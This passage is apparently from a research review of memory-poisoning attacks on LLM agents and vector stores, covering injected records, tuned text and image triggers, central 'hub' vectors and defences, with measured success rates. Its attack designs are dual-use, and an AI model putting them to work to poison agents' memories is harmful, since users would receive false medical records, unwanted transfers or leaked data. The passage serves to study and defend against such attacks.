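Success fell by more than half on MIMIC-III but changed little on the other two datasets. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and structured similarly for every patient, so a genuine question about one patient's weight closely matches a question about another's. The chosen term in MIMIC-III is also only a number, which probably contributes little to the embedding. A drug name or a product description takes up more of the sentence and makes the request more distinct.

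The write rate on MIMIC-III also fell, from 100% to 82.2%, although Dong and colleagues describe it as above 90% throughout. That decline is too small to explain the whole drop in success. They report no separate retrieval rate, so the role of competition can only be inferred.

Injected records can also compete with one another. When Dong and colleagues attacked one term and then a second in the same store, the second attack succeeded in 30% of cases on MIMIC-III instead of 50%, and in 70% on eICU instead of 86.7%. They tested only one pair of terms on each dataset.

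Wang and colleagues tested MINJA on a much larger store of 2,000 genuine records, without rewriting. The injected records always reached the store, but one ranked first for only 45% of the target questions on the personal assistant, 6% on the medical agent and 36% on the financial agent. These rates count only first place, so they understate how often a search returning several records would have included an injected one.

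Wang and colleagues attribute the low ranks to the similarity between MINJA's stored requests and genuine ones, which means genuine records often outscore the injected ones. Because of this similarity, questions unrelated to the attack also sometimes retrieve an injected record. The agents' accuracy on ordinary questions dropped from 93% to 46% on the personal assistant, from 93% to 82% on the medical agent and from 87% to 44% on the financial agent. Losses of that size could alert users that something is wrong.

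Dong and colleagues observed a milder form of this on a question-answering agent that retrieves five records. For questions without the chosen term, an average of 3.2 of the five were genuine, and accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. When the agent retrieved eight records, accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, probably because more genuine examples reached the model.

### A retest with records about the same patient

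In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated MINJA's patient-swapping attack on a medical agent, adding the competition from genuine records that the original tests lacked. They used one pair of patients, one test question and 50 wordings of the misleading text.

In the baseline, the store was empty, the attacker made two requests and k was 3. The attack succeeded in 62% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the store instead started with six genuine records, four on general medical questions and two on the same patient, success fell to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and 0% with Llama-3.1-8B.

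Two relevant records out of six had a very large effect, but this attack was weaker than the original. It made two requests, whereas Dong and colleagues made 15 sets of five or six. Both requests still contained misleading text and the second patient's number, so the store never received the plain question, which is the easiest to retrieve.

Sunil and colleagues also used a different search method, ranking records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Every leftover word in an injected request increases its distance from the query. An encoder might still place the request close to the query because the two share a subject. The retest supports the general point about competition, but its numbers don't apply to vector stores.

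Increasing the attacker's requests from two to four made little difference. Raising k made more.

| Model | Use rate at k = 3 (%) | k = 5 (%) | k = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 20 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 13.33 | 27.27 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the share of searches that returned injected text rose from 26% to 50% and then 100% as k, the number of records retrieved, increased to 10. The experiment began with six genuine records and added four injected ones, so at k = 10 the agent received the entire store unless other records had accumulated.

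The use rate was 38% in this case and 62% with an empty store. GPT-4o-mini received the injected text every time in both cases, so retrieval cannot explain the gap. Genuine records apparently weaken an attack both by taking places in the top k and by giving the model a correct example to copy when they appear beside an injected record.

The Llama results don't allow the same comparison. Sunil and colleagues report an "injection success rate" for both models, but for Llama they describe it as the share of injected records that the agent accepted into memory. That share was close to 100% even when the use rate was zero. Some of the planned 50 runs also seem to be missing from the calculation, because 50 runs cannot produce a rate of 6.67%.

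Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. The size of the store is the weaker part of that argument, because most of those records concern other patients. A patient with a long history would have many genuine records near any question about them, but a patient admitted that morning might have none.

Records about the same subject also compete in a graph store. *ShadowMerge* (2026) describes an attack that adds a false relationship to an entity already in the graph. Adding more background records did not stop the attack, but it succeeded less often on shopping tasks after 40 background writes, which the paper attributes to competition around the same product. Yang and colleagues found lower retrieval rates after a long harmless history and likewise attribute them to growing competition.

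### Combining word search and vector search

Many systems run a keyword search alongside the vector search. The usual method is BM25, which scores a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It finds exact names and codes that an encoder may fail to distinguish from similar ones.

Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, attacked an agent that uses both. The agent, MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, writes and runs code for data analysis and keeps records of tasks that went well. Each search takes the top three records by BM25 and the top three by embedding, then returns every record on either list. An injected record therefore has two ways in:

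s_word(q) > g_word(q)  or  s_vector(q) > g_vector(q)

Here each g is the third-highest genuine score in its own search.

The attack begins with a documentation file containing code that the agent runs. The code builds a store of 110 records, of which 100 describe sound working methods and 10 present unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, as past successes. Srivastava and He then ran 12 queries, which returned 48 results. Of these, 23 (47.9%) came from the 10 injected records, although those records made up only 9% of the store.

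A few injected records can thus take a large share of the retrieved results, but the test favoured them. More than half of the 12 queries ask for a shortcut, such as bypassing failed quality checks or publishing old results without recomputing them. The 100 genuine records describe careful practice, so few of them would match such a request closely enough to compete with the injected records.

The attacker's file also supplied the 100 genuine records, so the attacker chose which records the injected ones competed with. An agent with its own history of similar tasks might have returned fewer injected records. Srivastava and He say that the agent adopts the unsafe methods, but they measured only retrieval, not how often the agent used those methods.

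They argue that the combined search strengthens the attack because a record needs to do well in only one of the two rankings. This reasoning is sound for a search that merges two lists, though genuine records also get two chances to appear. They did not run either search alone, so they cannot show how many of the 23 retrievals depended on the combination.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result for static document collections. In its tests, combining BM25 with vector search blocked every attack that used an encoder's gradients to tune the text. (Gradients show which changes to a text would move its embedding towards a target.) Text tuned this way may contain few of the query's words, which would give it a low BM25 score.

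Both findings can be true. A record that scores badly in one search may have too low a combined score if the system averages the two, but a high rank in either search is enough if the system keeps the top results from both. The type of text also matters. The injected records in *MemoryGraft* were plain sentences using data analysis vocabulary, so they could match a query by wording and by meaning.

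An attacker who can guess some of the query's words may also get injected text retrieved by a hybrid search. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) found that words shared with the query explained most of the damage to BM25 rankings. In a hybrid search with 162 long queries about scientific claims, two randomly selected query terms were enough for an exposure rate of 39.5%. With short queries, guessing a few terms could be close to knowing the whole query. The exposure rate measures retrieval from a static collection, not what a model did with the text.

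### Defending the ranking

The simplest defence is to retrieve fewer records by lowering k. In the tests by Zang and colleagues, reducing k from five to one roughly halved end-to-end use. But the agent then also retrieves fewer genuine records, including the correct examples that may have limited the attack in the retest by Sunil and colleagues.

Other defences change the retrieval score. Sunil and colleagues gave every record a trust score between 0 and 1, based on checks of the agent's answer and code. The agent stores only records with high trust. At retrieval, it excludes records below a threshold and ranks the rest by similarity and trust together. A record's trust declines with age.

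In tests with attack requests on two models, the defence failed in opposite ways. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidate records, so the store stayed empty and there was nothing to rank. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them malicious, and gave every accepted record the maximum trust of 1.0.

The false and genuine records had the same trust scores, so a retrieval threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them, and ranking by trust could not have put the genuine ones first. The trust score depended heavily on the model's evaluation of its own output, and a model that has accepted a false statement tends to approve answers based on it.

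Srivastava and He propose a check that does not depend on a record's content, though they did not test it. After completing and validating a task, the agent would sign the record with a private cryptographic key, and later searches would discard any record without a valid signature. Records that enter the store from an outside file would then never compete with genuine records for a place in the search results.

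Signatures would do less against MINJA, because the agent itself writes the misleading record while handling an ordinary user's request. It would sign that record like any other unless validation caught the error. The same problem arises when a memory writer paraphrases text from a web page into a record.

Their second proposal subtracts a penalty from each record's similarity:

score = α × cos(q, r) − β × risk(r)

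The risk term estimates how likely the recorded method is to break the agent's safety rules, and α and β set the balance between relevance and risk. The agent would also suppress any record whose risk exceeds a fixed limit, however similar it is to the query. This could be effective against a record that recommends skipping validation. But a record with the wrong patient number or a false party budget breaks no safety rule, so its risk would be low and it would keep its place in the ranking.

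## Records tied to a topic or a trigger

The condition for retrieval applies to one query at a time, but an injected record stays in the store while the user asks about many different things. Query coverage is the range of queries for which a record reaches the top k. With s(q) and g_k(q) as before, a simple measure of it is a probability over the queries a user actually sends:

coverage = P( s(q) > g_k(q) )

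A record with a coverage of 0.05 reaches the model in one search out of twenty.

Few studies measure coverage directly. Srivastava and He come close, reporting that 23 of 48 retrieved results were injected records. That figure does not show how many of their 12 queries returned an injected record. Each search returned three to six records, so the 23 could have come from as few as four queries or from all 12.

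An injected record can be limited to a narrow set of queries by topic or by trigger. A topical record surfaces for queries on its subject, however the user words them, while a triggered record surfaces only when the query contains a particular word, phrase or image.

If a user sends an assistant 200 requests in a month and ten are about travel, a false record naming a preferred booking site could be retrieved for all ten without further action by the attacker. A record tied to an odd phrase would be retrieved only if someone included that phrase in a request. When that happens, it is retrieved more reliably than the travel record, because few genuine records resemble text containing the phrase, while the travel record competes with everything the user has said about travel. The triggered record is also harder to find, because testing the agent with ordinary questions won't reveal it.

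### Related and unrelated queries

Pulipaka and colleagues measured how widely topical records affect later sessions. They tested 200 false statements about a user and 200 false instructions about agent actions, each in a new session. Half the sessions were on a related subject and half on an unrelated one.

For the statements about the user, each session was a conversation of three to six turns. A language model wrote the related conversations to touch on the subject of the false memory, and a second model rejected any that revealed it. The unrelated conversations began with real questions from a public collection of chatbot logs. For agent actions, each session was a task in a simulated workspace with its own files. Pulipaka and colleagues made the unrelated tasks by shuffling tasks between workspaces.

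They compared several ways of choosing which memories the assistant receives. In one, an external manager (a separate language model) read the request and every stored memory, then picked the memories it judged useful. In another, a vector search returned the top 5 or top 15 from a store of 40 to 60 memories. They separately measured the assistant's use of the false memory when it was already in the context window. The figures are ranges across six models.

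| False memory and later query | Retrieved by manager (%) | Retrieved by vector search, k = 5 (%) | Retrieved by vector search, k = 15 (%) | Used, once in context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, related | 90–95 | 90–92 | 97–99 | 42–85 |
| Behaviour, unrelated | 3–8 | 3–6 | 34–44 | 0–6 |
| Agent action, related | 94–98 | 100 | 100 | 60–89 |
| Agent action, unrelated | 13–18 | 98–99 | 99 | 6–17 |

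Behaviour memories are clearly tied to a topic. The 34–44% retrieval rate for unrelated conversations at k = 15 mostly reflects the small store, since picking 15 memories at random from 40 to 60 would include any given one 25% to 38% of the time. At k = 5, random picking would include it 8% to 13% of the time, and unrelated conversations retrieved the false memories less often than that.

By contrast, vector search retrieved agent-action memories for nearly every task. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between requests to an agent and instructions about how to work. The "unrelated" tasks were also less clearly unrelated here, because the shuffled tasks came from the same pool as the related ones, and many of the false memories are rules about how to finish a piece of work, which could fit most tasks in that pool.

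The subject of the conversation affected whether models used a false memory even more than it affected whether the manager retrieved it. GPT-5.4 followed a false behaviour memory in 42% of related conversations and in none of the unrelated ones. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 85% and 6%. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to "contextual assimilation", in which the false memory looks like useful background to the task, such as a preference, a constraint or a workflow rule. A model planning meals for a user who supposedly has diabetes can follow the false memory and still appear to be doing what the user asked. In an unrelated task, the same memory would not seem useful. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment varied only how closely the memory's subject matched the conversation's, not how useful the memory seemed.

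Pulipaka and colleagues also followed single attacks through all three stages on five of the models. When the manager chose the memories, false behaviour memories took effect in 41% to 74% of related conversations and at most 1% of unrelated ones. Attacks on agent actions succeeded in 60% to 66% of related tasks on four models, but in only 3% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, because it rarely stored the instruction. In unrelated tasks, the rate was at most 5%.

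For vector search, they estimate a much higher rate in unrelated agent tasks, up to 27.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That estimate takes its use rate from cases where the manager had picked the false memory, and Gemini followed it in 5 of only 12 such cases. A manager picks memories that look relevant, so those cases favour the attack. Placing every memory in the context window better approximates a search that always returns the false one, and the end-to-end rate on the same tasks was then 7%.

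### Fitting a record to likely queries

An attacker who wants a topical record retrieved can word it like the requests users are likely to make. Pulipaka and colleagues reworded their false memories this way, fitting each one to a single topic and keeping only versions that a language model judged to have the same meaning. Torres and colleagues also fit one record to one topic in GhostWriter, their attack on email assistants. They sort a public collection of emails into topics, find the topic closest to the request they expect, and reword the false text until it is similar enough to that topic on average.

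Both methods use the same score, the average similarity between a record m and n sample texts:

score(m) = (1/n) × [cos(m, q₁) + … + cos(m, qₙ)]

If all the vectors have length 1, a record's average score equals m · q̄, where m is the record's vector and q̄ is the average of the sample vectors. The highest average score any record can reach is |q̄|, the length of q̄, which is greater when the samples cluster more tightly. For two samples lying 20 degrees either side of a centre line, |q̄| is cos 20°, or 0.94. At 60 degrees either side, it is 0.50. A record aimed at a broad subject therefore has a lower average score and loses more often to genuine records that closely match a particular request.

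A record can have a high average score and still cover only some of the queries. Suppose the cut-off is 0.56. A record that scores 0.9 on half the queries and 0.3 on the rest covers half of them, while a record that scores 0.6 on every query covers them all. Both records average 0.6.

Torres and colleagues tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models. The attacker used a different encoder from the agents, so the attack did not depend on knowing the agents' encoder. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agents retrieved the injected record in 79% to 100% of cases, averaging about 94%. With the other two models, the rate fell as low as 57% on systems that transform text before storing it. Torres and colleagues explain that these models rewrote the text less accurately, so it matched the expected request less closely. After retrieving the record, the agents acted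 on it about 60% of the time on average.

Torres and colleagues also ran a standard prompt-injection text through the same set-up. It entered memory about as often, but it took effect in later requests at most 16.7% of the time. They attribute this to the text being rarely retrieved and not being tuned for later requests. The two texts also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fitting a record to a topic.

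The experiment provides little evidence about query coverage. Each scenario had only one later request, the one the attacker had targeted, so the results do not show how different a user's request could be before the record was no longer retrieved. The store was also small, built from 32 emails and calendar events.

### The geometry of a trigger

*AgentPoison*, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), established the usual design for triggered records. Each injected record pairs an ordinary request containing the trigger with a harmful way of handling that request. Since the search compares only requests, a new request containing the trigger should have an embedding close to those of the injected requests.

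To make that happen, Chen and colleagues search for a trigger t whose effect on the embeddings meets two aims:

compactness: make the average of |e(q + t) − μ| small

uniqueness: make the average of |e(q + t) − c| large

Here e(q + t) is the embedding of request q with the trigger added, μ is the average of those embeddings over many sample requests, and each c is the centre of a cluster of genuine records. Compactness draws all triggered requests into one small region, whatever else they contain. Uniqueness keeps that region away from ordinary requests. The injected records must also lead the model to the intended action, and a request containing the trigger must still read naturally.

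Some simple geometry shows why both aims matter. Suppose every triggered request, including those in the injected records, lies within a distance R of μ, and every genuine record lies at least D from μ. A new triggered request is then at most 2R from any injected record and at least D − R from any genuine one. The injected records outrank all the genuine ones whenever

D − R > 2R, or D > 3R

With R = 0.2 and D = 0.9, for example, the injected records are at most 0.4 away from the request and the genuine ones are at least 0.7 away. For vectors of length 1, ranking by distance gives the same order as ranking by cosine similarity. Compactness shrinks R, and uniqueness increases D. Because the actual method works with averages and cluster centres, it can still fail on individual requests.

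Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a medical-records agent. The table gives results for one pairing of model and encoder, with each aim removed in turn. Accuracy is measured on requests without the trigger.

| Version | Retrieved, driving (%) | Retrieved, questions (%) | Retrieved, medical (%) | Accuracy, driving (%) | Accuracy, questions (%) | Accuracy, medical (%) |
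|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | – | 91.6 | 66.7 | 73.0 |
| Full attack | 80.0 | 65.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| Without compactness | 63.0 | 38.6 | 82.0 | 90.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |
| Without uniqueness | 57.4 | 25.5 | 65.6 | 87.8 | 57.1 | 65.6 |

Removing either uniqueness or compactness as an aim lowers retrieval on all three agents. Removing uniqueness also lowers accuracy on ordinary requests, presumably because the injected records are then close enough to those requests to be retrieved. In Chen and colleagues' figures, this accuracy appears more sensitive to uniqueness than to compactness, although they write the opposite.

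The retrieval rate here counts only searches in which every returned record was injected. It averaged 81.2% across all the paper's set-ups. The paper also reports a rate of 62% with a single injected record in the store, but a search could meet this definition only if it returned just one record.

These results came from very few injected records: 20 among 23,000 on the driving agent, 4 among 10,000 on the question-answering agent and 2 among 700 on the medical agent. Chen and colleagues describe the share as below 0.1%, although on the medical agent it is nearly 0.3%. That agent normally starts with four records, but the researchers enlarged its store because almost every attack they tried worked against one that small.

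The attacker needs direct access to the store and a copy of the agent's encoder to tune the trigger. The encoder requirement is less strict because triggers tuned on one encoder also transferred to others, particularly those with similar training. Someone must also include the trigger in a later request.

Later attacks removed some of these requirements. Dong and colleagues did not need direct access or a tuned trigger. Wang and colleagues kept the trigger but planted it through conversation.

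### Image triggers in web agents

A web agent operates a browser by looking at screenshots of each page. If it also has a memory, it can use the current screenshot as the query. *MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this to put the trigger on the page, as a small visual mark, instead of in the user's request.

The geometry is the same as in *AgentPoison*, but in the embedding space of an image encoder. Screenshots containing the mark should lie close together and far from both unmarked screenshots and existing memories. The attacker plants three linked memory items. One matches marked screenshots, another contains the false goal, and the third is an image meant to make the model prioritize recalled memories over the user's request. The attacker can change the goal without retuning the other two items.

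A well-made trigger can make retrieval nearly certain without ensuring that the agent acts on the record. Zhang and colleagues tested three web agents, four models and four false goals, such as making a transfer at a mock bank or deleting a placeholder file. The retrieval rate was above 90% in 47 of the 48 combinations and 54% in the other. End-to-end use ranged from 23% to 99%. On the agent SeeAct with GPT-5.4, retrieval was above 96% for both the bank transfer and a goal of leaking private data. When the agent recalled the memory, it made the transfer in 29% of cases and leaked the data in 93%.

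When Zhang and colleagues removed the item that matches marked screenshots, retrieval fell to zero. They also adapted Chen and colleagues' method to screenshots. It retrieved almost as well as their own (90–98% compared with 95–99%), but its end-to-end rates were lower (68–87% compared with 80–94%). The older approach to retrieval therefore transfers to images with little loss, and most of the newer method's advantage comes after retrieval.

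The agents rarely recalled the injected items when the mark was not on the page. It is less clear whether the attack leaves ordinary work undisturbed. Task completion sometimes fell after poisoning and sometimes rose. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that each was calculated from only 17 tasks.

The attack still requires direct access to the memory, because the attacker adds items to it before the agent starts work. Zhang and colleagues call it a black-box attack, but they define the tuning in terms of the retrieval system's own image encoder. They report that triggers tuned on one encoder also worked to some extent on others. Their list of the attacker's powers includes writing to memory but not placing the trigger on pages the agent will visit. An attacker who runs one of those websites could place it there, but the record would then work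 only on that site.

### When the trigger is a product name

A record tied to an ordinary product name could count as either triggered or topical. The name is a fixed word that can bring up the record, as a trigger does, but queries containing it are usually about the product. One way to decide is to test a query that leaves the name out. If a user asks about kitchen mixers without naming a brand and the record is still retrieved, its coverage is topical.

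By that test, the product memories in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues look topical. One states that the user would choose KitchenAid mixers over any competing brand. The related conversations touched on each memory's subject without revealing its content, and the manager still retrieved at least 90% of behaviour memories, counting all five kinds together. Once in context, product memories influenced an average of 41.5% of related and unrelated conversations combined, the highest rate of the five kinds. Some models recommended the brand although the user had not asked for a recommendation.

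A product name also lacks the main advantage of a tuned trigger. Chen and colleagues could choose any wording that pushed requests into an empty region of the embedding space, but a product name already lies close to other text about the product. If the user owns the product and has discussed it with the agent, genuine records lie in the same region, D is small, and the condition D > 3R fails. The injected record is then retrieved only if it ranks high enough in similarity to the request. The high success rates that Dong and colleagues achieved in a simulated shop depended partly on the absence of genuine records about the product.

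Chen and colleagues report 79% retrieval with a trigger of one token (a word or part of one). Their search had picked that token for its position, and the store held 32 injected records, so the result does not show that any single word would work.

Tuned triggers often still work when reworded. When Chen and colleagues rephrased the trigger in the request without changing the stored records, retrieval fell from 80% to 66% on the driving agent and from 99% to 85% on the medical agent. Vector search matches text by similarity of meaning, so a record tied to one product might also surface for a description of that product or for a close competitor.

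By contrast, if the product's name is the only term a record shares with a query, a keyword search would return the record only when the user types that name. The same record could therefore be tied to a topic in a vector search and to a trigger in a keyword search. A system that merges both result lists would return it both for queries on the topic and for queries that contain the name.

Tying an injected record to a product name helps an attacker because users type the name without being prompted. However, the record must compete with genuine records and is more likely to be discovered, since people who ask about a product often know enough to doubt a false claim about it.

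### Defences that limit coverage

Having a model check each memory for relevance can greatly reduce the retrieval of injected records in tasks unrelated to their subject. In unrelated agent tasks, the manager tested by Pulipaka and colleagues retrieved 13% to 18% of the false memories, while the vector search retrieved nearly all of them. In related tasks, the check gave almost no protection. For example, a false rule about where to upload a finished report is relevant to a request to finish the report, so a manager that selects relevant memories will retrieve it.

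Torres and colleagues add other grounds for rejection. Their retrieval screen drops a memory that is irrelevant to the request, contains instructions from an untrusted source, makes external claims the agent cannot verify, or contradicts trusted information. Together with their strictest policy on saving, the screen kept average end-to-end attack success below 12% on three models and at 20% on Llama 3.1 8B. The screen mattered more on Llama because the saving policy admitted 77% of the injected texts there. They did not test attackers who knew about the defence or measure the four grounds separately.

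Relevance checks are less suited to catching triggered records, because these can contain a plausible request on the right subject. Rewording the query is more direct because it may remove the trigger before the search. When Chen and colleagues had a model rephrase whole queries, their attack still succeeded end to end in 50% of cases on the driving agent and 62% on the question-answering agent. Wang and colleagues used a more effective paraphrasing defence against the same attack, probably because it reworded both the queries and the stored records they were matched against.

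A query can't be reworded when it is a screenshot. Zhang and colleagues instead tried two general safeguards, a fixed set of safety rules and a model that classifies unsafe content. On SeeAct, the rules lowered the attack's end-to-end success from 94% to 78%, and the classifier lowered it to 76%. On their third agent, the rules lowered it from 80% to 76%, and the classifier lowered it to 51%. Neither safeguard checks where a memory came from or why a particular page caused it to be retrieved.

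## Records that answer almost any query

A record tied to a topic or a trigger reaches the model for only some of a user's requests. A record with coverage close to 1 would come up in nearly every search. Some vectors come up unusually often even when no attacker is involved. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) studied how often each point in a dataset appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. The average count is always k, because every point has k neighbours. In data with many dimensions, however, most points have low counts and a few, called hubs, have very high ones.

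*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found that this imbalance grows with the number of dimensions. It can be severe in text search. *HypRAG* (2026) describes a test that retrieved the top ten results for each of 6,980 queries from a set of 100,000 passages. With one method of reducing a text to a single vector, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in any result. At least 30% could not have appeared, because there were only 69,800 places in the results, but the rest were absent because the same few passages appeared repeatedly.

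An attacker who wants a record to be retrieved for many queries can try to make it a hub. On geometric grounds, the centre of the stored vectors is a promising place for it.

### Why a central vector is close to everything

Suppose that each embedding has 768 coordinates, a common size, and that each coordinate is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The centre is the point whose coordinates are all 0. A record's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 768 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is about √768, or 27.7. Two records differ in each coordinate by a number with variance 2, so the distance between them is typically √1536, or 39.2.

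These distances vary little, because high and low values mostly cancel out over hundreds of coordinates. The distance between two records rarely differs from 39.2 by more than 3. Even in a store of a million records, a record's nearest neighbour would typically be about 35 away. A vector at the centre is only 27.7 away, so it is closer to almost every record than any other record is. No genuine record lies at the centre, because all 768 of its coordinates would have to be close to 0 at once.

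With ten coordinates, the centre's advantage disappears. A record is about 3.2 from the centre and typically 4.5 from another record, but individual distances vary by about 1 either way, which is large compared with the gap between these two distances. In a store of 100 records, a record's nearest neighbour is typically about 2.5 away, so it is usually closer than the centre.

### When the centre wins

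Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, proved a condition under which this happens. They assume that n stored vectors come from one normal distribution, which may vary more in some directions than in others. Let m₁ be the sum of the variances in all directions, m₂ the sum of their squares, and L the largest variance. For a chosen failure probability δ, the condition is

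2(m₁ − 2√(m₂t₂)) > (1 − 1/n)(m₁ + 2√(m₂t₁) + 2Lt₁)

where t₁ = log(2/δ) and t₂ = log(2(n − 1)/δ). If it holds, a given stored vector is closer to the centre than to any other stored vector, with probability at least 1 − δ. The left side is a lower limit on the squared distance to every other vector, and the right side is an upper limit on the squared distance to the centre.

In the example with 768 coordinates and a million records, with δ set to 0.05, the left side is about 1,072 and the right side about 882, so the condition holds. With ten coordinates and 100 records, the left side is negative and the condition fails. The centre may still win in that case, because the limits are conservative.

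Li and colleagues also give a rougher version that is easier to interpret:

m₁²/m₂ ≳ log(n/δ)  and  m₁/L ≳ log(1/δ)

m₁²/m₂ is the effective dimension, the number of directions that carry a substantial share of the variance. It is 768 if all 768 coordinates vary equally, but only about 4 if one of them carries half of the total variance. Uneven variance therefore makes a central hub harder to create. A larger store does too, but its size matters only through its logarithm, which doubles between 1,000 records and a million.

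Most vector stores compare records by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. In the example above, the centre has no direction, so it could not act as a hub. Real embeddings usually share a common direction. If random pairs of records have an average cosine of 0.25, the average of all the unit-length vectors has length 0.5, and a record pointing the same way scores 0.5 on average against the rest. To be retrieved, it must still outscore the best genuine records, not just the average one. Li and colleagues derive a similar condition for cosine similarity, using an approximation at one step.

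Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, found that encoders with more "anisotropic" embeddings were easier to attack, whereas Li and colleagues find that anisotropy weakens a hub. The two papers use the word for different properties, so the results need not conflict. Ben-Tov and Sharif measure how similar random texts are on average, which reflects the common direction a hub can exploit. Li and colleagues measure how unevenly the vectors spread around their average. An encoder's vectors can share a strong common direction and still spread fairly evenly around their average.

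### Many centres instead of one

Texts on different subjects form separate clusters, so the centre of a whole database may lie far from all of them. A vector at the centre of one cluster is closer to queries on that subject and competes with fewer genuine records. Li and colleagues tested both kinds of centre on text from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. The centre of the whole database was often the nearest neighbour in small databases, but less often as they grew towards 100,000 vectors. When they divided the data into clusters of about 100, the cluster's centre was nearest in more than 74% of cases by cosine distance, whatever the size of the database.

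In their main test, Li and colleagues divided each database into more than 3,000 clusters and inserted vectors close to the cluster centres, one for every hundred genuine vectors (a 1% poisoning rate). They ran 3,000 queries on each dataset, with three encoders. The table shows the results for an exact search.

| Dataset | Encoder | Top-10 places taken by injected vectors (%) | Queries returning at least one (%) |
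|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Contriever | 77.0 | 93.4 |
| HotpotQA | BGE | 72.7 | 94.4 |
| HotpotQA | GTE | 68.1 | 90.4 |
| MS MARCO | Contriever | 54.9 | 72.1 |
| MS MARCO | BGE | 29.6 | 46.2 |
| MS MARCO | GTE | 30.5 | 48.1 |
| Natural Questions | Contriever | 52.9 | 72.6 |
| Natural Questions | BGE | 57.9 | 80.3 |
| Natural Questions | GTE | 47.2 | 69.9 |

Large databases usually speed up search with an approximate index, but this gave little protection. Li and colleagues report that, across index types, injected records took 68–81% of the places in the search results on HotpotQA and 29–58% on MS MARCO, although one index gave 65% on HotpotQA. Elsewhere they give a figure of roughly 80% across datasets and models, but only the HotpotQA results come close to that. They estimate about 30% for vectors placed at a single global centre.

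A rate of 1% requires many vectors when the database is large. MS MARCO has about nine million passages, so the attacker would need about 90,000. With Contriever, cutting the rate to 0.1% reduced the share of places the attacker's vectors took from 77% to 41% on HotpotQA and from 55% to 15% on MS MARCO.

The attack was weaker for queries in dense regions, where the ten closest genuine documents are very similar to the query. As with topical records, close genuine competitors raise the score needed for retrieval. The decline was gradual, and injected vectors still took a substantial share of places in the densest regions. The attack was also weaker on three older collections of vectors with 96 to 128 dimensions, where injected vectors took only 11% to 26% of places. This fits the theory that the attack weakens in lower dimensions, although those vectors also differ from text embeddings in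 other ways.

The attacker may not need to see the stored vectors. Li and colleagues also computed cluster centres from public queries, using the same encoder as the target database. On 10 of 14 datasets these vectors took more than 30% of the places, and on several they did better than vectors computed from the target's own documents. Queries tend to lie in a different region from the documents that answer them, so a centre computed from queries can be closer to new queries than any document is.

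The four failures were datasets whose queries and documents have similar embeddings. One was Quora, where both are questions. Many agents that learn from past tasks also compare new requests with old requests, so outside queries might work poorly against them, though nobody has tested this.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the vectors keep working as a database changes. Deleting up to half of the genuine vectors slightly strengthened the attack by removing competitors. Adding vectors from other datasets, equal to half of the original database, weakened the attack by about one percentage point on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, the attack took 33% of places, less than half of its share in the main test, though Li and colleagues call the effect limited.

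### An earlier hub made from an image

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) showed how many queries a single hub can match. Their main test used a search engine that finds photos from written captions, with 5,000 photos and 25,000 captions. They made small changes to one image, guided by 100 random captions. The altered image became the top result for 21,136 of the captions, while the strongest natural hub was the top result for 102.

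Matching text to images made this easier. The encoder places captions in one region and images in another, so even a photo and its correct caption have an average cosine similarity of only 0.311. The altered image averaged 0.392 across all captions, so it outranked many correct photos.

Hubs ranked first for only 4% to 20% of queries in image-to-image searches. They reached the top ten for 67% to 91% of queries, but that collection held only 200 images. The caption result is therefore weak evidence of how hubs would rank in a store where queries and records are both text.

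### Countermeasures and their costs

One approach changes the embeddings or the scores so that no vector stays close to everything. Li and colleagues tested three such methods with Contriever. Recall here measures how many of the right results the search still returns.

| Method | Top-10 places taken (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53–77 | – |
| Z-score normalisation | 65–83 | 86–90 |
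| Centred normalisation | 2–12 | 59–77 |
| noHub | 1–47 | 5–11 |

Centred normalisation subtracts the average vector from every embedding and rescales the result to length 1. This removes the common direction that makes a central vector effective, but it also makes the search miss between a quarter and two fifths of the correct results. The noHub method makes the search nearly useless, and Z-score normalisation leaves the attack at least as strong as before.

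Zhang and colleagues tested a gentler correction on their image hubs, querybank normalisation, which lowers the score of any item that keeps appearing in results for a bank of typical queries. It cut the share of captions for which the universal hub ranked first from 85% to zero and slightly improved ordinary searches. It did little against hubs aimed at one cluster of related captions, which still ranked first for 95% of their targets. The correction also has to be recalculated whenever the collection changes. With a version that needs less computation, the universal hub returned to the top ten for 45% of captions.

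Another approach is to find and remove hubs. Li and colleagues drew a small sample of stored vectors from each cluster, used them as probe queries, and counted how often each vector in the database came up. They deleted any vector whose count was more than twice the median among vectors that came up at least once. When the injected vectors were computed from the database itself, this cut their share of the search results on HotpotQA from 77% to 7%, and recall stayed at about 95%. With an approximate index, the probe searches took seconds.

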